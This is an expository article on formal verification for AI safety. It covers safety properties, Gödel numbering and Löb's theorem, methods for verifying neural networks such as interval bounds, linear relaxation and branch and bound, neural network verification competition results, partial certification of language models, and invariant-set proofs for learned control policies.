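# Formal proof of AI safety properties and the limits of self-referential provability

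## What it means to prove something about a program

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or machine meets a stated requirement. Computer scientists developed its methods for ordinary software and hardware. AI safety researchers now apply them to trained neural networks, and some propose relying on such proofs for the safety of far more capable systems. Since the 1930s, logicians have also studied what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Their results matter for AI whenever a system that reasons by proof has to rely on the proofs of another system like itself.

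### Policies, specifications and safety properties

A proof about an AI system usually concerns its policy, the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. The policy is typically a trained neural network. A driving policy, for instance, takes in camera images and the car's speed and returns a steering angle and a brake pressure. The proof must show that the policy meets a specification, which is a formal statement of acceptable behaviour. "Drive carefully" is too vague to be a specification, but "the gap to the car ahead stays above two metres" becomes one once someone defines how to measure the gap and which car counts as the car ahead.

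Most specifications in this area express safety properties. The term goes back to Lamport (1977), *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, which distinguishes safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes the idea by modeling a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as the set of runs it allows. P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has some finite initial part σᵢ such that no continuation of σᵢ lies in P. This means that a violation happens at an identifiable moment and nothing afterwards can repair it. "No collision occurs" is therefore a safety property. "The program eventually answers" is not, because however long the user has waited, the answer may still come. "The program answers within ten seconds"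 is a safety property, because once ten seconds have passed without an answer, no later answer can satisfy it.

This sense of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one. As Alpern and Schneider point out, a safety property cannot require that something eventually happens. A policy that keeps the car parked forever satisfies "the car never drives into a pedestrian", so a useful specification must also require progress. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so these two kinds are enough to express any property.

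### Proofs and the systems they belong to

Lamport distinguishes informal proofs, which are rigorous enough to convince an intelligent and sceptical person, from formal proofs, which are detailed enough, and written in a precise enough system, for a computer to check. Formal proofs are the kind that matters here.

A formal system T is a fixed set of axioms together with rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds that a machine must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A proof in T is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A proof checker is a program that goes through the sequence line by line and accepts or rejects it. Checking always ends, but finding a proof may take ingenuity or a very long search. The standard example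 of a formal system is Peano Arithmetic (PA). Its axioms describe zero, the step from one number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if a property holds for 0, and holds for the successor of every number that has it, then it holds for every number.

A formal system T is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. An inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, so its proofs carry no information. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. Suppose T can neither prove nor refute the sentence "program Q outputs 7 at some point", and Q in fact never does. Adding the sentence to T as an axiom produces a system that is still consistent but has a false theorem. Computer scientists also apply "sound" to verifiers, which are programs that establish that a system meets a specification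 or check a proof that it does. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it accepts every true claim in its class.

Lamport's own example is the easiest way to see how a short proof can cover an unlimited number of cases. One process, the producer, puts messages into a buffer that has room for b of them, and another, the consumer, takes them out. A counter s records how many messages the producer has sent, and a counter r records how many the consumer has received. In the actual program the counters wrap round at a fixed value larger than b, but the argument is simpler if they grow without limit. Before each deposit the producer waits if s − r = b, and the consumer waits if s − r = 0. The claim is that the number of messages in the buffer is always between 0 and b.

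The two processes can interleave their steps in too many ways to try them all. Lamport attached an assertion to each point in each process. He then checked that the assertions hold at the start, that each step of a process leads from a true assertion to a true assertion, and that no step of the other process makes a true assertion false. For example, once the producer has found that there is room, the consumer cannot make that false, because it only ever makes more room. These checks cover every interleaving of every length. An assertion that is true throughout every run is an invariant, and according to Alpern and Schneider, a proof of a safety property rests on an argument of this sort.

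### Proof compared with testing

Suppose a small program triples any whole number it receives, and we want to check that it never outputs 7. A tester would run it on many inputs. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that 3,000 independent trials all pass is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 clean trials, the tester can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. In general, n clean trials support a bound of about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million trials. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a system that acts a million times a day would still fail about a thousand times daily. The bound also applies only to inputs that arise the way the test inputs did, so it does not cover inputs an adversary chooses.

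The proof takes one line: 7 is not a multiple of 3. It covers every whole number and doesn't rely on a statistical confidence level. The seL4 project, which maintains a formally verified kernel (the innermost part of an operating system), says the advantage of verification over testing is that it can prove the absence of bugs as well as their presence. Singh and Chawla make a similar case for AI models in *Position*, arguing that formal methods give stronger grounds for trust than bug finding and benchmarking.

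If the tripling program runs on a processor that stores whole numbers in 64 bits, results wrap round to zero at 2⁶⁴. Given the input 12,297,829,382,473,034,413, the program then outputs 7, because three times this number is twice 2⁶⁴ plus 7. The proof is still valid, but it concerned whole numbers of any size, and the processor does not compute with those. Random testing would almost certainly have missed the error too. Only one 64-bit input produces 7, and 3,000 random trials would have about a 1 in 6 quadrillion chance of hitting it, although someone who wanted to make the program fail could find it with pencil and paper.

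### The premises of a proof

Every safety proof is therefore conditional. It shows that the specification holds if the model and the assumptions hold, and it covers every case its premises describe and no others. Adding the premise that inputs to the tripling program stay below a third of 2⁶⁴ would make the claim true of the 64-bit machine as well, provided that something enforces the limit. For a policy that acts in the physical world, the premises include a world model, which is a mathematical description of how actions change the environment. A world model is much harder to get right than integer arithmetic.

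Errors can enter a proof at several points, including the model. Lamport's proof about the buffer, for instance, depends on the premise that reading or setting a counter is a single indivisible operation. A model can also make a claim trivially true. If the model has no way to press a key, then "no letter appears on the screen unless someone typed it" is easy to prove, but the proof gives the user no information about the keyboard.

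The specification can fall short of what its author meant. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a hypothetical AI tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A proof checker would accept this proof because it only checks whether the proof establishes the statement it receives.

A proof concerns formulas that represent the program, and a person or tool has to translate the program into those formulas. A compiler separately translates the source code into the instructions that the machine runs. The original correctness proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler was correct. The seL4 project has since removed that assumption for moderate levels of optimisation by using an automatic tool to verify the output of the compiler and linker. The proof checker is also a program, and a bug in it could cause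 it to accept an invalid proof.

A proof about software has to assume that the hardware works. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware, that it works according to its specification, and that it runs within its operating conditions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* also lists correct management of the processor's caches. The proof leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code that a kernel programmer would normally count as part of the kernel.

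Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some serious enough to crash servers. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quoted a passage of the paper on a mailing list for safety engineers. According to that passage, the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the thin layer of code that joins the verified part to the rest, and more than eight months of work, including a deliberate search for bugs in the verified protocols, found none there. MIT's lecture notes on the study, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, add that a specification can promise too little or too much. Three systems are a small sample,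 but in these the proofs appear to have held, and the errors found were outside them.

### How arithmetic can describe proofs

A formal system can prove things not only about programs but also about proofs, including its own. The language of PA refers only to numbers, so logicians give every formula and every proof a number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through one standard scheme. Each symbol first gets a number, such as 1 for "0", 2 for the mark ′ that means "the next number after", and 5 for "=". The formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. These numbers then become the exponents of the first three primes, and the product, 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430, is the formula's code. Because every number greater than 1 splits into primes in only one way, a machine can also recover the symbols from the code. The number 18 is 2¹ × 3², which yields the sequence 1, 2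 and so the expression 0′, the system's name for the number one. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a code by the same method.

Checking a proof is now a calculation, because a machine can decode any two numbers x and y and decide whether x codes a T-proof of the formula that y codes. An arithmetical formula, Prf(x, y), expresses this relation. If n is the code of a sentence φ, then the sentence "there is a number x such that Prf(x, n)" is true exactly when a T-proof of φ exists. Logicians abbreviate this sentence as □φ. It belongs to the language of arithmetic, so if T contains a modest amount of arithmetic, a proof in T can use □φ as a premise or derive it as a theorem.

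A machine can always decide whether a particular number codes a proof of φ (Prf), but no general procedure decides whether such a number exists (□φ). A search through 0, 1, 2 and so on will find a proof if there is one and will otherwise run forever.

### Four statements about one claim

Let φ be the sentence "this program never outputs 7". Four different statements about it are easy to confuse.

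- φ is true. The program does not output 7 on any input at any time. This is a fact about the program and involves no formal system.
- T proves φ, in symbols T ⊢ φ. Some finite proof in T ends with φ. Anyone who has the proof can run a checker on it.
- T proves □φ. Some proof in T ends with the sentence that a T-proof of φ exists. The theorem is about code numbers, and it mentions the program only by way of the code of φ.
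- T proves □φ → φ. Some proof in T shows that if a T-proof of φ exists, then the program never outputs 7. This leaves open whether there is such a proof and how the program behaves.

For the tripling program, with whole numbers of any size and PA as T, all four statements hold, so this example doesn't show how they differ. A different program does. It goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and for each one outputs 7 if the number codes a T-proof of 0 = 1 and 0 if it does not. T is consistent if and only if this program never outputs 7.

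Suppose that T is sound and contains enough arithmetic. Then φ is true, but T does not prove it, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. T does not prove □φ either, since a sound system does not prove that a proof exists when none does. T also does not prove □φ → φ, because by Löb's theorem it proves this implication only if it also proves φ.

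Some steps between the statements are always valid. If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because the proof has a code number and T can prove by calculation that this number passes the test. If T proves φ, it also trivially proves □φ → φ. Going from "T proves φ" to "φ is true" requires that T be sound. Going from "T proves □φ" to "T proves φ" requires at least that T's theorems be true when they state that a number with some checkable property exists, and consistency alone does not guarantee this.

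The implication □φ → φ causes the most trouble because it is true for every φ if T is sound, but its truth does not guarantee that T can prove it. Levine distinguishes what the system can prove about itself, which includes whether it can prove □φ → φ, from what people outside the system believe about it. An engineer who has a proof of φ and trusts T can check that proof and conclude that the program never outputs 7. An AI system that reasons in T and learns only that a proof exists has only □φ, and it needs □φ → φ to conclude anything about the program.

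This raises two questions. What can people prove about systems whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote? And what can a system that reasons by proof prove about its own proofs, or about those of a successor that reasons the same way?

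## Proving what a neural network outputs

The most basic provable claim about a trained network concerns a single pass from input to output. The claim is that for every input x in a chosen set X, the output f(x) lies in a chosen set Y of acceptable outputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that reads distances from a laser sensor and then goes forward, left or right. X contains every reading within a small error of the one that an obstacle straight ahead would produce. Y contains the outputs in which "forward" does not get the highest score. If the claim holds, sensor errors of that size cannot make the robot choose to go forward at that moment. Behavior over many steps is a separate problem, because each action changes what the robot senses next.

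A verifier may prove the claim, return a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside Y), or run out of time, which often happens with larger networks.

### Why the question is hard

Most work on this question concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron is on in the first case and off in the second. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is a linear function of its input, which is easy to check. Checking every pattern is hard because n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ of them.

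The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons in 6 layers, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and five outputs, one per advisory. Each neuron can be on or off, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, conceivable patterns. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a solver called Reluplex, used it to check ten properties of these networks, and proved that the search for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly, whenever one existed, would also quickly solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

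*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes test networks that Edoardo Manino made for the annual competition, and they show why. Each network encodes an instance of 3-SAT, the classic NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

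One encoding makes each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Each clause gets one neuron, which for the clause above computes ReLU(c − a − b). This is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true. Inputs such as 0.5 have no logical meaning, so for each variable v two more neurons compute ReLU(v) − ReLU(2v − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these differences. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that answered every such question quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

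The question is still decidable, unlike some questions about programs in general, because a verifier could in principle check every pattern. Practical methods are designed to avoid checking them all.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. It has two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its output is y = h₁ + h₂. The claim to prove is y ≤ 3.

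The method that requires the least computation, interval bounds, tracks only the smallest and largest value each quantity could take. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same holds for h₂, so y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because it allows h₁ and h₂ to reach 2 together, although h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ only when x₂ = −1.

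We can fix this by splitting the inputs on the sign of x₂. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, then x₁ + x₂ is at most 2 and x₁ − x₂ is at most 1, so y ≤ 3. If x₂ is between −1 and 0, the two bounds swap, and again y ≤ 3. The two cases cover every input, so this proves the claim.

The true maximum is 2, which the network reaches at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. A slice in which x₂ varies by w gives y ≤ 2 + w, so thinner slices give tighter bounds. Proving y ≤ 2.01 takes 200 slices, and no finite number proves y ≤ 2.

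Linear relaxation keeps more information. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below. When z lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never exceeds z/2 + 1, the line that joins its values at the two ends. This gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1.

Adding the two inequalities cancels x₂ and leaves y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, so linear relaxation proves the claim without any split. If we split on the sign of x₂, the lines fit more closely and the bound falls to 8/3.

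We can also split the problem by whether each neuron is on or off, which gives four cases here. If both neurons are on, y = 2x₁. If only h₁ is on, y = x₁ + x₂; if only h₂ is on, y = x₁ − x₂; and if both are off, y = 0. In every case y is at most 2, so this split proves the exact bound, which no number of slices could. The general procedure, called branch and bound, computes a bound, stops if it is good enough, and otherwise splits the problem into cases and repeats for each.

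Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound because they can only overestimate the range of outputs. Neither is complete. Without a split, interval bounds failed to prove the true claim y ≤ 3, and linear relaxation would fail to prove y ≤ 2. Branch and bound over neurons is also sound, and it is complete for ReLU networks if it can continue until every case is linear and solve each case exactly. That may take exponentially many cases, so a tool that is complete in theory can still time out.

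The strongest verifier in recent competitions, α,β-CROWN, combines these techniques and runs them on graphics processors. It carries linear bounds through the network layer by layer. Where a later layer subtracts a neuron's output, the tool needs a lower bound on ReLU(z), which can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1. The α part of the tool adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as possible. If the bound is still too weak, the tool splits neurons into on and off cases, and the β part includes each case's assumption when recalculating the bounds. For smaller networks it can also call an exact optimisation solver. Marzari and colleagues list the tool as sound and complete, but note that completeness for methods of this type depends on exhaustive branching or an exact solver.

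### What the tools can settle

VNN-COMP runs every tool on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in its regular track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In July 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

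That percentage describes the competition's problems, which proposers choose to be informative. For several benchmarks, they removed the claims that a simple method could already prove. Results on individual benchmarks show more about what the tools can do.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Claim | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advisories satisfy the ten properties | 186 of 186 |
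| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes leave an image's label unchanged | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels leave the label unchanged | 18 of 18 |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 123 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days to solve, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within a 116-second limit per problem, and α,β-CROWN solves many of them in about two seconds.

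The difficulty of a problem depends on more than the network's size. VGGNet-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the ViT networks, which are small vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGGNet-16 problem and left more than a third of the ViT problems open. Difficulty also depends heavily on the extent of X, because if the inputs vary so little that most neurons stay on or off throughout, there are few cases to split. The architecture matters too, since transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

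The tool ACT reported proving all 200 ViT claims, but the competition's organisers could not confirm this. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers elsewhere as incorrect.

Eight of the 13 tools received at least one such mark. The count includes both false claims of proof and missing or invalid counterexamples, so it overstates unsoundness. Agate, for instance, received 955 marks, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. SobolBox is unsound by design because it estimates the range of outputs from samples. α,β-CROWN received its only mark on a benchmark that its own team had proposed for catching unsound verifiers. Some networks in that benchmark contain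 hidden counterexamples that standard searches miss.

The rules also leave some errors undetected. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A tool that falsely claims a proof is not penalized if no other tool finds an input that refutes it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a tool that reports that a claim holds usually supplies nothing others can check. Ladner and colleagues list it as a long-term goal to require a checkable proof in such cases. These proofs are needed in practice for tools such as Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code and which took second place in 2026. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems and none of its answers was marked incorrect, which is good evidence about those problems but does not prove the program sound.

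Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen contributed six image classifiers trained this way. One of them labelled 83.5% of unaltered test images, all small colour photographs, correctly. α,β-CROWN could certify that it would still label 66.0% of the test images correctly if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For the corresponding network with changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Robustness can be proved at this scale, but these networks misclassify many images even when nothing has been changed.

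### Transformers and language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a sound verifier that can only query the model must in the worst case try every sequence in the domain. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ sequences of length 20. A verifier that uses the model's weights does not have to try them all, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, identify graphics memory as its practical limit, because standard tools need the weights and the coefficients of all the bounding lines to fit on a single processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt techniques from large-scale training to spread both over several processors.

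Researchers have so far certified parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers the attention computation in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters in the version tested, for 480 queries drawn from five text samples. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study the simplified networks that researchers fit to a model's layers to interpret what the model computes. They represent each word by a region that contains the word and its synonyms, and prove an upper bound on how far the simplified network can deviate from the original layer anywhere in such a region. They can do this for every layer of GPT-2, but only one layer at a time. No verifier can yet track the set of inputs through the whole model, so they construct each layer's input set separately from the values that altered sentences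 produce there, and each proof assumes that the layer's inputs fall within that set.

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) verify only the small network that selects a robot's actions. A large vision and language model interprets the camera image and the instruction, then passes this network a short vector of numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 units, also receives direct sensor readings, such as distances to obstacles. Corsi and colleagues check that its action is safe in a given region of sensor readings for every vector the large model could send, so the result holds even if the large model badly misinterprets the scene. The method works for "do not move towards a nearby obstacle" because that requirement depends on distances alone. It would not help with a requirement that depends on what the instruction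 means.

Their guarantee is also weaker than a proof, because the verifier they use relies partly on sampling. It establishes, with a chosen probability, that at most a chosen fraction of the region it certifies is unsafe.

For complete language models, the achievable guarantees are statistical. In the conference keynote *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, Singh (2026) presented methods for certifying properties such as secure code generation and the absence of catastrophic answers in conversation. He claims that the methods generalize better than benchmarks and red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke failures).

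A statistical certificate typically starts with a precisely defined probability distribution over prompts, such as all the prompts a given program can produce by rewording a request and adding distracting text. The certifier draws prompts at random, judges each answer, and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of a bad one. If 5 of 50 answers are bad, the exact 95% interval runs from about 3% to 22%. The method works for a model of any size because it uses only the model's answers. Its advantage over a benchmark score is that the certifier states exactly which population of prompts the result applies to, even when there are far too many to list.

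This is still very different from a proof that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Like any bound from testing, the certificate permits failures and does not cover prompts that an attacker chooses. The result also depends on who or what judges the answers, and if the judge is another language model, its errors affect the count. Singh and Chawla list proofs that trained models satisfy safety properties as a use of formal methods, but for a full-sized language model, "certify" now usually means something closer to careful testing.

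### Shorter proofs from understanding

The worked example has a shorter proof than any given so far, and it establishes the bound that 200 slices only approximate. The proof relies on recognizing that the network computes ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), which for any numbers a and b is the largest of 0, a, b and a + b. With a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, the four candidates are 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁, and none can exceed 2.

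Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea on trained transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from a network's weights, what algorithm it has learned. The researchers trained small transformers to output the largest of K numbers, using 151 random starting points and four values of K, and wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies that each establish a lower bound on a model's accuracy. At one extreme, a proof can run the model on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof's length grows exponentially with K, and four numbers with 64 possible values each make 16.8 million inputs. At the other extreme, a proof can use an explanation of how the model finds the largest number and check only that the weights fit it.

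The shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. They also seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise. The weights of a trained network differ from any tidy explanation by many small, patternless errors. In practice these errors mostly cancel, but a short proof cannot check each combination and has to assume that they all add up in the worst direction. The resulting loss of tightness compounds from one step of the computation to the next. This is a serious difficulty for larger models, which have more steps and which nobody has explained as completely.

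Later work changes the network to make the proof easier. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a paper on explaining transformer circuits in a form that a solver can check, reports an experiment on a model the size of GPT-2. Transformers repeatedly rescale their internal values by an amount that depends on the input, which is hard for a solver to handle. The experiment replaced all 25 of these operations with fixed linear ones during 5,000 steps of further training, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 0.0087, to 3.2056. Ladner and Althoff similarly retrained one of GPT-2's simplified networks with the verifier's bound as part of the training objective, and the proven gap between it and the original layer fell by about 90%. Both results suggest that some of the looseness in current proofs comes from training, and that retraining can remove part of it. Neither proves what a complete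 language model will output.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most of these proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. For example, suppose a network computes h = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) and then y = h − 100,000,000. Over the real numbers, y = x for every x between 1 and 2, so one can easily prove that y ≥ 1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the addition rounds back to 100,000,000 and the program outputs 0. As with the tripling program on a 64-bit processor, the proof is valid, but the machine computes a different function from the one in the proof.

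Trained networks rarely contain anything so extreme, but rounding affects results near the edge of Y. The order of additions changes the rounding, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware or software. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, two algebraically identical versions of a model appeared to disagree substantially because of rounding in a 16-bit format.

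The organisers of VNN-COMP changed their rules in 2026 because of this problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the claim being tested, so one tool's proof of the original claim and another tool's "counterexample" that existed only because of the tolerance could both count as correct. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly in X, and the organisers recompute its output with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output breaks the claim only when they allow an error of 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the result does not count as evidence against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so a case on the boundary might come out differently elsewhere.

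A verifier can include rounding errors in its bounds, and the developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say that their tool does this on ordinary processors. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* instead uses exact arithmetic with fractions for the models it passes to the solver, which removes rounding from the proof but not from the deployed program. The simplest protection is to leave a margin between the claimed bound and the true maximum. In the worked example, the claim y ≤ 3 leaves a margin of 1, far more than the rounding error in so small a network. The claim y ≤ 2 leaves no margin, so even if it is proved over the real numbers, rounding could push the computed output above 2.

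### Which properties have a formal statement

The method requires mathematical descriptions of both X and Y, which are straightforward to write for many useful properties. A property might require an output to stay within a range, a label to stay the same under small changes to the input, or an output to rise whenever a certain input rises, as when a network predicts how many records a database query will return. The specification language introduced for the 2026 competition can also express claims that compare two networks.

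Natural inputs are harder to describe, since nobody can define the set of all photographs of an airport taxiway by listing limits on pixel values. One VNN-COMP benchmark places a second network in front of the controller that steers the aircraft. The second network generates a camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent other variations in the scene. The verifier then checks the combined network over a region of these four inputs. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so applying it to a real aircraft requires assuming that the camera produces no others.

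The gap is wider for language, as the safeNLP benchmark illustrates on a question closely related to honesty. A chatbot should disclose that it is a machine when a user asks, and European law now includes a requirement of this kind. Part of the benchmark tests a small classifier that recognises such questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers reworded each question in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. This classifier and a second one for medical queries produced 1,080 claims, of which α,β-CROWN proved 418 and refuted the other 662.

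Even the 418 proofs establish little about disclosure. A new wording of the question may fall outside the box, and some points inside a box may not correspond to any sentence. The specification also doesn't cover whether the chatbot answers truthfully once the classifier recognises the question.

Honesty in general has no agreed formal definition. A model that gives a false answer may simply be wrong, so a definition would have to compare what the model outputs with what it internally represents as true. Y would then depend on the model's internal state as well as on its words. Researchers try to read such states from the simplified networks described above, but the readings are fragile. Ladner and Althoff retrained one of these networks to be more faithful, then tried to prove that its 20 most active features would stay among the most active when synonyms replaced words in the sentence,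 but succeeded for only two or three. They attribute this at least partly to GPT-2, whose predicted next word changed for 21% of the sentences in which they replaced a single word with a synonym.

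## Proving that a learned policy stays safe over time

A policy can cause an accident even if each of its outputs satisfies a proved safety property. Suppose a verifier has shown that a driving policy never accelerates when an obstacle is less than 5 metres ahead. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. By the time the rule applies, the car cannot avoid the collision, even though every output has obeyed the rule.

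Marzari and colleagues also point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, because each action changes the inputs the policy receives later. For example, a one-centimetre steering error is harmless once, but 100 such errors, all to the left, put the car a metre out of place.

### Closed loops and invariant sets

A proof about behaviour over time has to cover the closed loop, which is the policy together with the environment it acts on. At each step the environment goes from a state x to a next state

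x' = f(x, π(x), w),

where π(x) is the policy's action, w is a disturbance such as wind, and f is the world model. The state contains everything the model needs to calculate what happens next, such as position and speed. The claim to prove is that no run from an allowed starting state ever enters a set of unsafe states.

One approach is to compute the reachable set, meaning every state the system could be in after one step, then two, and so on. The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so tools enclose each one in a simpler, slightly larger shape. Each step starts from the previous step's enlarged shape, so the excess grows. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug delivery system, this growth restricts such tools to finite time horizons.

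With an invariant set, we can prove a system safe without following it step by step. A set of states S is invariant if every step from a state in S leads to a state in S, whatever the disturbance. If S contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system stays safe forever, and the proof has to examine only one step. Lamport's proof about the buffer works in the same way.

A barrier function B describes such a set by assigning each state a number. B(x) is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no step leads from a state where B ≤ 0 to one where B > 0. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, contrast barrier functions with Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system eventually settles at a goal. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and decreases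 along every path, as the energy of a swinging pendulum decreases through friction until it hangs still.

A policy can be provably safe and never reach its goal, like the permanently parked car. Proving that it reaches its goal does not establish safety either. For example, a Lyapunov function for a drone's delivery point can prove that the drone arrives, but does not by itself prove that its path avoids a no-fly zone. A reach-avoid specification covers both by requiring the system to reach a target set without first entering an unsafe set.

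### A worked example

Let x be a vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, negative on the left and positive on the right. The vehicle leaves the lane if |x| exceeds 1. The world model is

x' = x + 0.5·π(x) + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

A policy that always output −x would halve the distance at each step, apart from the disturbance. The trained network only approximates this, but a verifier has proved that |π(x) + x| ≤ 0.2 whenever |x| ≤ 1. This means that π(x) = −x + e for some error e of at most 0.2 in size. Substituting this into the model gives

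x' = 0.5x + 0.5e + w, so |x'| ≤ 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7.

Every step that starts inside the lane therefore ends within 0.7 metres of the centre, so a vehicle that starts in its lane never leaves it. This means that the set |x| ≤ 1 is invariant and B(x) = |x| − 1 is a barrier function.

The same calculation shows where the vehicle ends up. If |x| is at most r, the next distance is at most 0.5r + 0.2, so the bound falls from 1 to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, and approaches 0.4. The distance |x| works like a Lyapunov function until the vehicle nears the band |x| ≤ 0.4. The proof cannot establish a tighter bound, because a constant error of 0.2 and a constant wind of 0.1 would hold the vehicle at exactly 0.4.

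The proof needs the relation between the network's input and output, not just the range of outputs. If the verifier had established only that |π(x)| ≤ 1.2, the bound on the next state would be 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.7. A reachability tool that loses this relation at each step also computes bounds that are too loose. Starting from |x| ≤ 0.2, it would compute bounds of 0.5, 0.95 and 1.625 over three steps. It could then no longer rule out that the vehicle has left the lane, although the true distance never exceeds 0.4.

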